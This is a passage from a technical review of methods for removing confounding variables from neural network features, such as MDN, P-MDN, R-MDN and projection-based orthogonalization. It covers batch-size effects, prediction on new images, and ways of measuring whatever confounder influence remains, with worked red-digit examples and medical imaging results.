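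Rügamer's earlier experiments measured how the delay depends on the number of columns in X. They compared semi-structured networks with and without the correction during training, using 1, 3 or 10 columns and 100 or 1,000 observations. The extra iterations grew roughly linearly with the number of columns. The delay was smaller with 1,000 observations, but with ten columns the corrected network still needed several times as many iterations as the uncorrected one. The number of features passed to the neural network made no apparent difference. Rügamer cautions that many other factors affect convergence, and that larger datasets generally need fewer iterations with or without the correction, so the benefit of more data may have little to do with the projection.

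The constrained fit's running time is less predictable. In Rügamer and colleagues' comparison with four fairness methods, it was the fastest on the census data, taking 1.11 seconds while the others took 1.13 to 15.02. On a dataset of bank customers it was the slowest, taking 13.20 seconds while the others took 0.56 to 2.68.

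## Mini-batches, stored coefficients and prediction on new images

So far, the correction coefficients for each batch have come from regressing its features on its X. This is a problem when a batch contains too few images for a good estimate, or when a new image arrives alone or without a recorded X.

### What small batches lose

If X has at least as many independent columns as there are images, the corrected features are all zero and the next layer receives no information. Rügamer points out that the relevant number of images is the batch size, not the dataset size. With 40 independent columns and batches of 32, the corrected features stay at zero throughout training, even if the dataset has a million images.

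After the validation split, the red-digit experiment has about 9,500 training images, which make 74 batches of 128 and a final one of about 26. Orthogonalizing the final batch against two confounder columns causes no trouble, but 30 columns would outnumber its images and could reduce its features to zero. Dropping incomplete batches avoids this.

An image can lose all its features even in a large batch. Suppose X has a column for each scanner, and only one image in the batch comes from scanner C. The regression predicts the average for scanner C, which is that image's own value, so all its residual features are zero. If two images come from scanner C, each keeps only half the difference between them. Rare categories therefore contribute least to training, although the practitioner may most want the network to be reliable on them.

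### When a prediction depends on the rest of the batch

If the network reruns the regression at prediction time, the same image can get different outputs in different batches. For example, a green 9 for which the stroke filter gives 6 might be in a test batch with seven green 0s that average 3. The batch has no red images, so the regression subtracts the overall average, 3.375, and leaves 2.625 for the 9. It leaves 0 if the batch instead contains seven other 9s that average 6, or if the 9 is the only image in the batch.

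Rügamer's Lemma 3.6 shows that some error remains even if the features have no real relation to X. Let x be a single confounding column and u a single feature, both with an average of zero. The true coefficient is zero, but a batch of b images gives the estimate

Σxᵢuᵢ / Σxᵢ²,

which is usually slightly off. If x and u are independent, its variance is about σ_U²/(bσ_X²), where σ_U² and σ_X² are the variances of u and x. The correction multiplies this coefficient by each image's x, so the extra error has a variance of about σ_U²/b. With p columns, the same calculation gives pσ_U²/b.

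For one column and a batch of 32, the typical error is about 18% of the feature's standard deviation. Doubling the batch size halves the error variance, but a clinic that sees one patient at a time cannot use larger batches. Rügamer confirmed this rate in a simulation with ten columns and prediction batches of 1 to 10,000. Switching the correction off at prediction time always gave the lowest prediction error, but this result depends on how the simulation generated its data.

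### MDN: a stored inverse and a running average

Lu and colleagues designed MDN to use information from outside the current batch. For N training images and batches of b, it works as follows:

1. Before training, compute (XᵀX)⁻¹ from all N images.
2. For each batch, with confounding features X_b and network features F_b, compute B = (N/b)(XᵀX)⁻¹X_bᵀF_b and pass on F_b − X_bB.
3. Update a running average of the coefficients, B̄ ← ηB + (1 − η)B̄, where η is between 0 and 1.
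4. For a new image, subtract its own X times B̄.

The factor N/b scales the batch's sum up to the size of the training set. With η = 0.1, the running average reduces random variation between batches about as much as averaging 19 batches would, although it also includes coefficients from slightly older versions of the network. A new image can be processed on its own, and the equation can still be solved when a batch has no images from one of the scanners.

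However, step 2 only approximates the batch's own regression. Suppose half the training images are red and X has a constant column. The formula then estimates the red images' average by dividing their sum by half the batch size, even if the batch contains more or fewer red images than that.

Suppose a batch has five red images and three others, and the stroke filter gives 3 for each red image and 6 for each of the others. The sums are 15 and 18, and dividing both by 4 gives 3.75 and 4.5. Subtracting these from the filter's outputs gives corrected values of −0.75 and 1.5, so the gap between the groups shrinks only from 3 to 2.25. An exact regression on the same batch would leave no gap.

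In random batches of 128, the number of red images typically differs from 64 by about 6, or 9%. The error this causes is proportional to the feature's average, so it is worst for features with a large average and small differences between images. Lu and colleagues chose the formula partly because they considered inverting a matrix at every step too slow. But with two columns the matrix is only 2 × 2, so the exact regression is better during training, and one can still store coefficients for prediction.

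The software package from the *deepregression* paper recalculates the projection for each batch by default. According to its *orthog_control* manual page, users can instead prepare the projection once before fitting, but this works well only for large batches, ideally ones that contain the whole dataset.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of batch size on their synthetic images, where a network that ignores the confounding feature can reach at most 83.3% accuracy. They added the label to the regression and averaged 100 runs. The table gives accuracy, with dcor² in brackets.

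| Batch size | No correction | MDN, first fully connected layer | MDN, convolutions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94.1% (0.399) | 90.7% (0.189) | 89.5% (0.181) |
| 1,000 | 94.1% (0.464) | 86.7% (0.043) | 82.8% (0.017) |
| 2,000 | 94.1% (0.479) | 82.4% (0.028) | 83.4% (0.003) |

With batches of 200, MDN in all these layers removed less than half of the excess over 83.3%. The near-perfect result came with a batch of 2,000, which is the whole dataset, so MDN's formula became the exact regression. Lu and colleagues also describe the 94.1% as training accuracy, so these figures are probably weak evidence of how well the running average works on new images.

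### P-MDN: learning the coefficients

*A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* makes the coefficients trainable parameters, which P-MDN updates alternately with the network's weights:

1. Hold the weights fixed and move B a little in the direction that lowers ‖F − XB‖².
2. Hold B fixed and move the weights in the direction that lowers the prediction loss, using F − XB as the features.

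The first step adds a small multiple of Xᵀ(F − XB) to B. It needs no matrix inverse and works with a batch of any size, because B accumulates information over many batches. If the features stopped changing, B would converge to the ordinary regression coefficients.

The paper also writes the method as a single objective, to be minimised over both B and the weights:

prediction loss + λ‖F − XB‖².

Minimizing this sum directly would reward the network for producing features that X predicts well, which is the opposite of the aim. The alternating steps avoid this because they never use the second term to update the weights, so an implementation should use them instead of the sum. Each step has its own learning rate, so λ is no longer needed.

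Because B is held fixed in the second step, the gradient doesn't pass through the regression, and the weights can strengthen colour in the raw features before B adjusts. The paper places a layer normalisation, which rescales each image's features to a standard average and spread, before most of its P-MDN corrections. Its stated purpose is stability, but it should also limit this growth. Shah and colleagues found it hard to balance the two aims, and P-MDN's results varied widely between runs.

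When the task was to sort people into four diagnostic groups using 1,262 brain scans from three sources, batch size affected P-MDN's accuracy much less than MDN's. P-MDN's accuracy was 51.3% with batches of 20 and 51.9% with batches of 240, the largest feasible size. MDN's rose from 41.2% to 46.2%. But the dcor² between the outputs and the source of the scan was slightly lower for MDN at both sizes (0.132 and 0.137, against 0.155 and 0.158). In this experiment, small batches seem to have lowered MDN's accuracy without making it worse at removing information about the source.

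### R-MDN: updating the coefficients image by image

R-MDN uses recursive least squares, a method from signal processing that updates a regression without going back to earlier data. It stores the coefficients B and a matrix S, its current estimate of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For a new image with confounding features x (as a column) and network features f (as a row), the update is

e = f − xᵀB
k = Sx / (1 + xᵀSx)
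B ← B + ke
S ← S − kxᵀS.

Here e is the error of the old coefficients on the new image, and the gain k determines how far the coefficients move to reduce that error. S starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. Shah and colleagues tried multiples of 10, 100 and 1,000, and in each case the estimates quickly approached those of an ordinary regression.

For example, the red-channel filter's values for the four red images are 4, 6, 5 and 9, and X is the redness column alone. If B starts at 0 and S at 100, the gains are 0.99, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25, and the coefficient becomes 3.96, 4.98, 4.98 and 5.99. The coefficient is almost exactly a running average of the filter's values, and it ends close to their true average of 6.

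For a batch of b images, the same update uses

K = SX_bᵀ(I + X_bSX_bᵀ)⁻¹

as the gain. This requires inverting a b × b matrix, so small batches are cheap. The cost of an update doesn't depend on the size of the training set, and the method never needs all the data at once. It can therefore be used in a study that collects scans over many years.

Shah and colleagues also present R-MDN as better suited to vision transformers, which process the images of a batch in parallel, because MDN would have to combine information across the batch. This advantage is clearest when R-MDN takes one image at a time. Its batch version also combines information across images, so the two methods differ more in how much computation they need than in principle.

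A weakness is that the gain keeps shrinking. After ten epochs on 9,500 images, a new batch of 128 moves the coefficients only about 0.1% of the way towards the values that batch alone would give. Features from the untrained network still count as much as current ones, even though the weights have changed greatly since then. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the stored sums become estimates as the features change, but found them reliable in practice.

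They also add a small constant λ to the diagonal of S. In their synthetic test, larger values of λ removed more of the confounding feature, which they attribute to smoother updates. A larger S also keeps the gain from shrinking towards zero, so faster adaptation may partly explain the result. For the adolescent brain scans, they set λ to 0.

### How the three methods compare

Shah and colleagues repeated the synthetic test with 2,048 images and a wider range of batch sizes, again with 100 runs each. The table shows how many percentage points average accuracy was from the 83.3% ceiling.

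| Batch size | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.49 | 10.49 | 10.50 | 10.52 | 10.55 |
| MDN | 8.13 | 4.93 | 3.21 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| P-MDN | 4.65 | 3.49 | 1.85 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| R-MDN | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.19 | 0.19 |

R-MDN was clearly best for batches of up to 64. At 256 it was further from the ceiling than the other two methods. At 1,024 it was again the closest to the ceiling, although MDN left the least dependence on the confounding feature. With batches of 2, MDN's dcor² was 0.977 in one group of images and 0.999 in the other, against about 0.4 without correction. When its coefficients are badly estimated, MDN subtracts the wrong multiple of X from every image's features, which can add X to features that contained little of it.

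The batch size that MDN needs varies even between similar experiments. Lu and colleagues' network was still 6.2 points above the ceiling with batches of 200, while Shah and colleagues' was within about half a point with batches of 256. Neither paper therefore gives a safe minimum, and practitioners have to test several sizes.

On the synthetic data that arrived in five stages, R-MDN's average distance from the ceiling was 0.02 to 0.03, depending on the dataset. P-MDN's was 0.04 to 0.05, and the uncorrected network's was 0.18 to 0.28. MDN's was 0.13 to 0.25, but MDN was at a disadvantage because it had to train a separate network on each stage. In a vision transformer, R-MDN reduced the distance from 0.110 to 0.061 on the dataset in which both the confounding feature and the legitimate cue changed.

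In a harder dataset, the confounding spot appeared in a new part of the image at each stage. After the network had trained on all the stages, R-MDN reduced the distance from 0.124 to 0.046. On stages the network had not yet trained on, the distance fell only from 0.250 to 0.238. Coefficients that describe a confounding feature in one part of an image don't necessarily help when it appears in another.

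MDN's most awkward result is on the adolescent brain scans, where it left more than twice as much dependence on stage of puberty as no correction did. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the batch size of 128. But if X contained only the puberty score, the child's sex and a constant, 128 images should be enough for an exact regression. Such a regression would remove only about 2% of the variation in an unrelated feature. A likelier cause is that MDN uses XᵀX from the whole training set instead of from the batch, especially as the network applied the correction after every layer except the last.

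R-MDN's lead over P-MDN is less clear on these scans. P-MDN had the lower dcor² for boys (0.003 against 0.010) and R-MDN had the lower dcor² for girls (0.009 against 0.011). The networks differed more in the gap between their accuracy for boys and for girls, which was 0.2 percentage points for R-MDN, 4.3 for P-MDN and 2.9 for the uncorrected network.

### Can one switch the correction off?

Rügamer's remedy for batch-dependent predictions is to use the raw features at prediction time, which requires neither a batch nor X. The deepregression software has adopted this remedy, and its *Options for orthogonalization* shows that the correction is off at prediction time unless the user changes the setting. Its test script, *test orthogonalization*, predicts the same 500 observations in batches of 10 and of 100, and checks that the predictions are identical with the correction off and different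 with it on.

Identical predictions may still be poor, though. Rügamer argues that a network trained with the correction learns raw features that are already orthogonal to X, leaving nothing to subtract in a large batch. Lemma 3.6 assumes this orthogonality. But the training loss depends only on the residual features, so its gradient does not push the network to remove X from the raw ones.

The simulation that supports the advice drew X and the network's inputs independently, so the raw features were orthogonal to X from the start. A confounding feature in an image is visible by definition, so the raw features will usually depend on it. Before switching the correction off, one should regress the raw features on X in held-out data and check that the coefficients are close to zero.

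### A test set without red

On green digits, the stroke filter's averages differ from those in training under every option. Adding the red-channel filter and a red 9 to the eight-image example shows what else can go wrong. With a constant column in X, the coefficients are 0 and 6 for the red-channel filter and 6 and −3 for the stroke filter. After the correction, both filters average zero for each digit in training. The table gives the averages that reach the next layer for new images, with the red-channel filter first. These averages hold if the stroke filter responds only to shape and red 9s are as red as red 0s.

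| Option | Green 0 | Green 9 | Red 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression rerun on equal numbers of green 0s and 9s | 0 and −1.5 | 0 and 1.5 | Not in this batch |
| Stored coefficients | 0 and −3 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| Correction off | 0 and 3 | 0 and 6 | 6 and 6 |

Rerunning the regression keeps the digits distinguishable here only because the batch is balanced. The code also has to drop the redness column, which is all zeros.

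Stored coefficients correct each image separately and remove the red signal from the red 9. They also subtract 6, the average stroke value for 9s, from the green 0's stroke value, because every non-red image in training was a 9. The green 0 therefore ends up at −3, lower than any training image. The next layer receives values that never occurred in training, although 0s still score lower than 9s of the same colour.

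With the correction off, the red-channel filter outputs 0 for every green digit but passes the red 9's full red signal of 6 to the next layer. A test set without red digits can therefore make switching off the correction look safer than it is, so the test set should also include red 9s.

### Getting better coefficients for new images

Once training is over, the weights no longer change, so there is no need to rely on a running average. Rügamer's post-hoc method adds up sums over batches to obtain the same coefficients as a regression on the whole dataset, and the same approach works for a layer's features:

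1. Run all the training images through the finished network in batches.
2. Add up XᵀX and XᵀF over the batches.
3. Solve once for B and store it.

For the first convolution in the red-digit network, this means storing two coefficients for each of 5,408 features. If the network has several corrections, one has to compute their coefficients in order from input to output, because each correction changes the features of later layers.

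Correcting a new image with stored coefficients requires its value of X. A hospital that corrects for race would have to record each patient's race to make a prediction that ignores it. If X is missing, a separate model could estimate it, but its errors could carry over into the correction. Another option is to use the average of X in the training data. This subtracts each feature's training average, which keeps the values near their usual range but doesn't remove the differences between colours.

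When an image comes from a scanner that was not in the training data, X is known but has no stored coefficient. If the scanners are coded against a reference category and the new one has no column, applying the stored coefficients treats it as the reference scanner. One alternative is to collect images from the new scanner and subtract their average features, but this would also remove some of the disease signal if the new hospital has sicker patients.

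The table lists the main options for prediction and what each requires.

| Option | X needed for a new image? | Other requirements | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the regression | Yes | A large batch with a typical mix of images | Output depends on the other images |
| MDN's running average | Yes | Large training batches, and X for the whole training set beforehand | Inaccurate coefficients |
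| P-MDN's learned coefficients | Yes | Careful tuning of two learning rates | Results vary between runs |
| R-MDN's final coefficients | Yes | A starting value for S, and a choice of λ | Coefficients lag behind the features |
| One pass after training | Yes | Access to the training images | No coefficient for a new scanner |
| Average of X | No | Stored coefficients | Differences due to X remain |
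| Correction off | No | Raw features already orthogonal to X | The full signal of X returns |

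## Measuring the influence that remains

After training, a practitioner needs to know how much influence the confounding feature X still has. They can measure how closely X is related to a layer's features or to the predictions, or change X and see whether the predictions change.

### The reported influence of red

Rügamer and colleagues measure influence with their evaluation model, the regression on X whose coefficients should all be zero after a correction. For a yes-or-no feature and a linear regression with an intercept, the coefficient is the difference between the two groups' averages. The coefficient misses differences in spread, which squaring the residuals can expose, and for a numeric feature it also misses curved relationships.

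In the red-digit experiment, a plot of red's estimated influence on the first convolutional layer shows none remaining after the correction. The projection sets this coefficient to zero whatever the features are, so the plot is not independent evidence that the correction works. The coefficient would also be zero in an untrained network, or in one whose later layers recover the colour perfectly. If X has no constant column, it can be zero even when the groups' averages differ, as they did for the stroke filter.

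The coefficient is still useful for checking the code, because any nonzero value indicates a mistake. Learning more requires measuring it where the projection does not force it to zero, such as at the model's output or on held-out images corrected with stored coefficients. The green and blue test digits cannot be used for this, because they include no red images from which to estimate a red average.

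*Erasing the Wrong Thing* criticises a similar check in concept erasure, where researchers train a linear probe on the corrected features and confirm that it does no better than chance. On the data used to fit the correction, the best linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result is not evidence about new data.

### Why a large p-value does not show absence

Rügamer and colleagues compute a p-value for each coefficient, which is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero. They treat an influence as removed if its p-value is 0.05 or higher. But a real influence can also have a large p-value if its estimate is imprecise.

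In the census data, for example, the coefficient for the racial category "Other" was −0.165 (p = 0.594) in the uncorrected income model and −0.131 (p = 0.609) after the correction. This counts as a success even though the estimate hardly moved. The corrected figures imply a standard error of about 0.26, so a 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.37. That range covers anything from a 47% reduction to a 45% increase in the predicted odds of a high income.

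The p-value also depends on how large the influence was to begin with. On the chest X-rays, the ordinary projection reduced all four coefficients by similar proportions.

| Feature | Before | After projection | Reduction | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.237 | 0.453 | 80% | below 0.0001 |
| Black | −0.483 | −0.117 | 76% | below 0.0002 |
| Male | 0.064 | 0.014 | 78% | 0.192 |
| White | −0.050 | −0.015 | 70% | 0.603 |

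The projection was about equally incomplete in all four rows, although someone judging by the p-values would conclude that it failed in the first two and succeeded in the last two.

A better approach is to set the largest acceptable influence beforehand, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that bound. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) did this for a different question, whether chest X-ray models that encode patients' age, race or sex more strongly also expose those patients more. On one dataset, all 72 correlations were at most 0.035 in size and every confidence interval lay within ±0.056, so they counted as equivalent to zero. On a second dataset, only 22 of 28 correlations met the criterion. For a corrected network, the interval should also account for variation between training runs, because a regression on one network's predictions reflects only the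 variation between images.

### Squared distance correlation

dcor² also registers differences in spread and shape. For a set of images, one computes it in three steps:

1. Find the distance between the features of every pair of images i and j, and the distance between their values of X.
2. From each distance, subtract image i's average distance and image j's average distance, and add the overall average. Call the results A_ij for the features and B_ij for X.
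3. Compute dcor² = ΣA_ijB_ij / √(ΣA_ij² × ΣB_ij²), summing over all pairs.

Squared distance correlation (dcor²) is high if images that differ in X also tend to differ in their features. In the eight-image batch, the red-channel filter's dcor² with redness is 0.92 before the correction and 0.29 after it. Some dependence remains because the filter's values still vary among the red images and are all zero for the others, even though the two groups' averages are now equal. The stroke filter, corrected with a constant column, has the same values in both groups, so its dcor² is 0.

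With unlimited data, a dcor² of zero means complete independence. In a sample, this formula gives values that are too high, especially with many features and few images. Shuffling X among the images and recomputing dcor² shows what value to expect from chance alone. A low value can also mislead, because the distances combine all the features, and a few that carry colour may barely affect the distances if there are hundreds of others.

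Lu and colleagues calculate dcor² separately within each class because, when X is correlated with the label, any feature that helps with the task would also depend on X if measured across classes. This is impossible for the red-digit training images, because redness does not vary within either digit.

A model can have a low dcor² without any correction for the confounder. In Shah and colleagues' experiment on skin lesions, PackNet, a method for learning from successive datasets that takes no account of age, reached 0.047, compared with 0.048 for the best version of R-MDN.

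### A random forest as the evaluation model

Rügamer and colleagues also replaced the regression in the evaluation model with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent curves and interactions. The forest predicts a model's outputs from X, and its importance scores indicate how much each feature in X contributes to the prediction. A permutation test then repeatedly shuffles the data to break any real link between the features and the outputs. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an importance at least as high as the original.

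They applied this check to their constrained fit on four datasets, covering income, bank customers, reoffending and health in retirement. The forest detected significant remaining influence only in the bank data, while the linear evaluation model had detected none in any of the four. The bank data have a single confounding feature, apparently a numeric one, so the remaining influence may be a nonlinear relationship whose best-fitting straight line is flat.

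For a feature like redness, the forest would add nothing, because with one yes-or-no input it can learn only two averages, just as a regression with an intercept does. It would find no influence in the red-channel filter's residuals, even though their dcor² is 0.29. The forest becomes useful when X contains numbers or several features that may interact. The tests on the four datasets used regressions on fixed features, so the good results do not carry over directly to a network corrected during training.

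### Training a probe to read X

A probe predicts X from the features. One trains it on some images, tests it on others, and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value. After a linear correction, the probe has to be non-linear, because a linear one will find little even if much of X's influence remains. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed age and sex from the features of models for retinal photographs. Linear probes then did no better than chance. But on the larger of two datasets, a small neural network could still tell from one model's features whether patients were 60 or older, with an AUC of 0.72, the same as before the removal.

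The result also depends on the choice of probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested several on the same erased text features. A neural network reached 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the most common value. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on the concept of representation, points out that choosing a decoder involves an assumption about what the system itself can decode. For a corrected layer, a sensible choice is a probe at least as flexible as the layers after it.

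A flexible probe may succeed by memorising examples. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control from language research that gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Researchers subtract the probe's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real ones. With medical scans, keeping all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set avoids much of the problem.

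A correlation between X and the label causes more trouble. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for a concept may use features that belong to the main task, even when the concept's own features would identify it perfectly. A high score may therefore come from the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calculates how well the label alone predicts a yes-or-no X:

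AUC = ½ + |β|/2,

where β is the difference between the two groups in the share of positive labels. If 90% of the patients on one scanner are ill and 10% of those on another, β is 0.8 and the diagnosis alone identifies the scanner with an AUC of 0.9. A probe that scores higher must be using something else.

However, a lower score does not rule out leakage. The same paper describes an attempt to hide whether patients had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with their diagnosis. After the erasure, a probe detected tubes less accurately than the diagnosis alone would have, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. One should therefore probe within each label. This is not possible with the red-digit training images, where β has a size of 1 and the label alone therefore gives a perfect AUC.

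### What an accurate classifier must do on the red digits

The same problem affects the network's predictions. Suppose it classifies a share a₀ of the training 0s correctly and a share a₉ of the 9s. Since the 0s are exactly the red images, it calls a share a₀ of the red images "0", and a share 1 − a₉ of the others. The difference is

a₀ − (1 − a₉) = a₀ + a₉ − 1,

which is also the coefficient from regressing its "0" predictions on redness with an intercept. If the network gets 99% of each digit right, the coefficient is 0.98, whether it uses only colour or has never seen a coloured image. The coefficient is zero only if a₀ and a₉ add up to 1, as they do for guessing.

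Using probabilities instead of predicted labels does not help. If the network classifies every image correctly, it assigns each red image a probability above 0.5 of being a 0 and every other image a probability below 0.5, so the average probabilities of the two groups must differ.

On these training images, red always has some influence on an accurate network's output, and a strong influence is no evidence that the network relies on colour. Red's coefficient can still be zero after the first layer, because later layers can separate the digits non-linearly. Only images that break the link between colour and digit, such as green 0s and red 9s, can show whether those layers use colour or shape.

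### Information that is present but unused

Even a probe that controls for the label shows only that a layer contains information about X, not that the prediction depends on it. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a linear probe on a language model's final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the chance rate.

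Medical models show a similar mismatch. On a small glaucoma dataset, Sharma found that DINOv2, a general image model, encoded age less strongly than RETFound, a model for retinal images (a linear probe explained 34% of the variation in age from DINOv2's features and 65% from RETFound's). Yet removing age and sex lowered the AUC for glaucoma more with DINOv2 (by 0.090) than with RETFound (by 0.057). *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites research in which chest X-ray models trained for diagnosis encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that the X-ray models had learned little or no racial shortcut.

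*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether a network uses information by removing or changing that information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Removal can also mislead, because accuracy can fall even when the network did not rely on what was removed. Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers that did not use a concept, then removed the concept with a standard method that projects out the directions a probe has found. Accuracy fell because the method also destroyed useful features, and on one dataset it fell to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated.

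Sharma's test is designed to avoid this error:

1. Pair each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, so that age and sex no longer predict the disease.
2. Train a classifier on the pairs with and without the directions for age and sex, and record the loss in AUC.
3. Do the same with age and sex shuffled among the patients, and subtract that loss, which is the cost of removing any two directions.
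4. Repeat with 20 different pairings.

If the drop in performance from removing age disappears after matching, the classifier had been exploiting the link between age and disease in the sample. If a drop remains, the disease probably changes the image in some of the same ways as ageing, so removing age also removes signs of the disease. On the small glaucoma dataset, which had too few patients to match on sex as well, matching on age was enough to eliminate the drop. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a small drop remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex too. The test cannot detect effects below about 0.005 AUC, and it underestimates the overlap between signs of ageing and disease because the classifier can rebuild some of the erased signal from related features.

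### Breaking the link and varying the feature's strength

Accuracy on a counterfactual test set measures use more directly, since a network that relies on colour will make mistakes when colour is misleading, as the uncorrected one did on the green and blue digits. But accuracy can also be low because the images are hard, so it needs a reference. Kumar and colleagues define a spuriousness score for this purpose:

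ψ = |1 − Acc/Acc*|.

Acc is the network's accuracy on the combinations of X and label that go against the training pattern, and Acc* is the accuracy, on the same images, of a reference classifier that does not use X. If these are 80% and 96%, ψ is 0.17. Kumar and colleagues obtain the reference classifier by training on examples that all have the same value of X. That cannot work for the red digits, because all the red training images are 0s, so the reference has to be a network trained on greyscale images instead. Reporting which accuracy is higher also helps, because ψ does not show whether the network did worse or better than the reference.

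Changing the colour can alter many predictions without altering accuracy, for example by turning 5% of them from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. For the digits, one can recolour each test image and count the predictions that change. Kumar and colleagues did the equivalent with artificial sentences and measured the change in predicted probability, which had a correlation of 0.83 with the spuriousness score.

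If the corrected network needs X at prediction time, a test that changes the colour in the image has to change the recorded colour too. Changing only the record is a useful second test of how much the prediction depends on the correction and how much damage a wrong record would do.

One can also weaken the feature step by step. Shah and colleagues multiplied the intensity of the confounding spot by factors from 1 down to 0. R-MDN's accuracy stayed level, while the uncorrected network's fell sharply. P-MDN and BR-Net, which trains its features against an adversary trained to predict the confounding feature, withstood some weakening of the spot but failed when it was gone. A test at a single intermediate strength could have made all three corrections look successful.

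For the digits, one could gradually blend pure red into grey while keeping the sum of the three colour channels constant. This only removes the colour, so it does not show how the network treats a red 9. Accuracy may also fall because images without the colour are unfamiliar to the network. Changing an irrelevant property by a similar amount, such as the shade of the background, gives a rough idea of how much of the fall is due to unfamiliarity.

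### Differences in error rates between groups

A network with good average accuracy can still fail often for one group. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on faces, the uncorrected network's accuracy was 95.2% for the lightest of six skin shades and 87.6% for the darkest. With MDN after the last convolution and the first fully connected layer, accuracy was 96.2% and 91.0%, so the gap shrank from 7.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

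The groups compared should differ in X, the confounding feature. Shah and colleagues compare accuracy for boys and girls, but in their brain-scan experiment sex is the label and stage of puberty is the confounding feature. Comparing girls at early and late stages of puberty would be more direct, because a network that relies on puberty would tend to mistake girls at early stages for boys.

Averaging over runs can also hide a bias. MDN and R-MDN both had an average gap between boys and girls of 0.2 percentage points. But the gap's standard deviation across the test folds was 8.4 points for MDN and 1.8 for R-MDN, so MDN must have favoured boys in some folds and girls in others.

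Error rates can differ between groups even when the network does not use X. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* cites findings that chest X-ray models underdiagnose disease in Black patients, and later work in which such disparities tended to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the mix of diseases. A network can also use X and still err equally often in each group, so equal error rates do not prove that it ignores X.

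### Which measurements to report

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of X at the output, on data where X and the label are unrelated | Average influence on predictions | A bound chosen beforehand |
| dcor² within each label | Linear or non-linear dependence in the features | dcor² with X shuffled |
| Several non-linear probes within each label | Information that later layers could recover | Always guessing the most common value |
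| Accuracy for each combination of X and label | Reliance that causes errors, and who bears them | A network trained without X |
| Share of predictions that change with X | Use of X, even if accuracy stays the same | Changing an irrelevant property |
| Accuracy as X goes from full strength to absent | How strong a change the network can withstand | The uncorrected network |

When nobody can change X in the images of a real dataset, Sharma's matched comparison can replace the last two rows. If the measurements conflict, the conclusion about whether the network uses X should rest on those that change X or break its link with the label. The others help to find the reason.

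If the coefficient after a corrected layer is zero but accuracy on the counterfactual images is poor, later layers have probably recovered X, and a non-linear probe at each layer can show where. If dcor² is low but predictions change with X, the signal may be confined to a few features or may bypass the layer where dcor² was measured. If error rates differ between groups but changing X has no effect, the likely cause is something else that differs between them, such as image quality or disease severity. Low influence with low accuracy may only mean that the network has learned little.

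A probe may also find X in the features even though changing X does not change the predictions. The network can then be used as it is, but further training could lead it to use that information. When Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on the small glaucoma dataset, its AUC stayed at about 0.83, while the correlation between the glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Anyone who retrains such a network should repeat the measurements, even if its accuracy has not changed.

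## What the correction costs, and when another method is better

A network's features can be related to X because X changes the image, or because the label changes the image and is correlated with X. A regression on X alone subtracts both effects, so the stronger the correlation between X and the label, the more useful information it removes.

Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, calculated the loss for tasks in which the label influences the input, as a disease changes a brain scan or the choice of digit determines the strokes. Suppose all variables have a variance of 1. Let s be the strength of the relation between a feature and the label once X is accounted for, and r the correlation between X and the label. After the correction, the covariance between the feature and the label is

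s(1 − r²).

If the digits were equally common and colour matched the digit in 90% of the images of each colour, r would be 0.8 and 36% of s would remain. On the red digits, the absolute value of r is 1, so none of s remains.

### Adding the label to the regression

As a remedy, MDN regresses the features on X and the label together, then subtracts only the part attributed to X. Chaibub Neto proves that this keeps all of s.

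In a hypothetical set of three red 0s, one red 9, three green 9s and one green 0, colour predicts the digit three times out of four. A hypothetical filter outputs 3 for a 0 and 6 for a 9, and adds 2 if the digit is red.

| Image | Raw value | Regression on colour alone | Regression on colour and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 5 | −0.75 | 3 |
| Green 0 | 3 | −2.25 | 3 |
| Red 9 | 8 | 2.25 | 6 |
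| Green 9 | 6 | 0.75 | 6 |

The regression on colour alone estimates the effect of red as 0.5, the difference between the red average of 5.75 and the green average of 5.25. The estimate is below the true effect of 2 because most red digits are 0s, which have low values. After this correction, a red digit still scores 1.5 more than a green digit of the same kind, and the average gap between 9s and 0s is 2.25 instead of 3. The regression that also includes the label finds the true effect, and subtracting it gives red and green digits of the same kind the same value.

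The label-adjusted values would still fail Rügamer and colleagues' evaluation model. Regressing them on colour alone gives a coefficient of −1.5, because red digits are mostly 0s. A fairer check is whether X influences the values among images with the same label.

The model can make a prediction for a new image without its label, because the correction subtracts only the stored coefficient for X. In Chaibub Neto's simulations, with two inputs and two confounders, linear models predicted at least as well after the label-adjusted correction as after the ordinary one. But when the true relations were not linear, the confounders still had some influence on the predictions.

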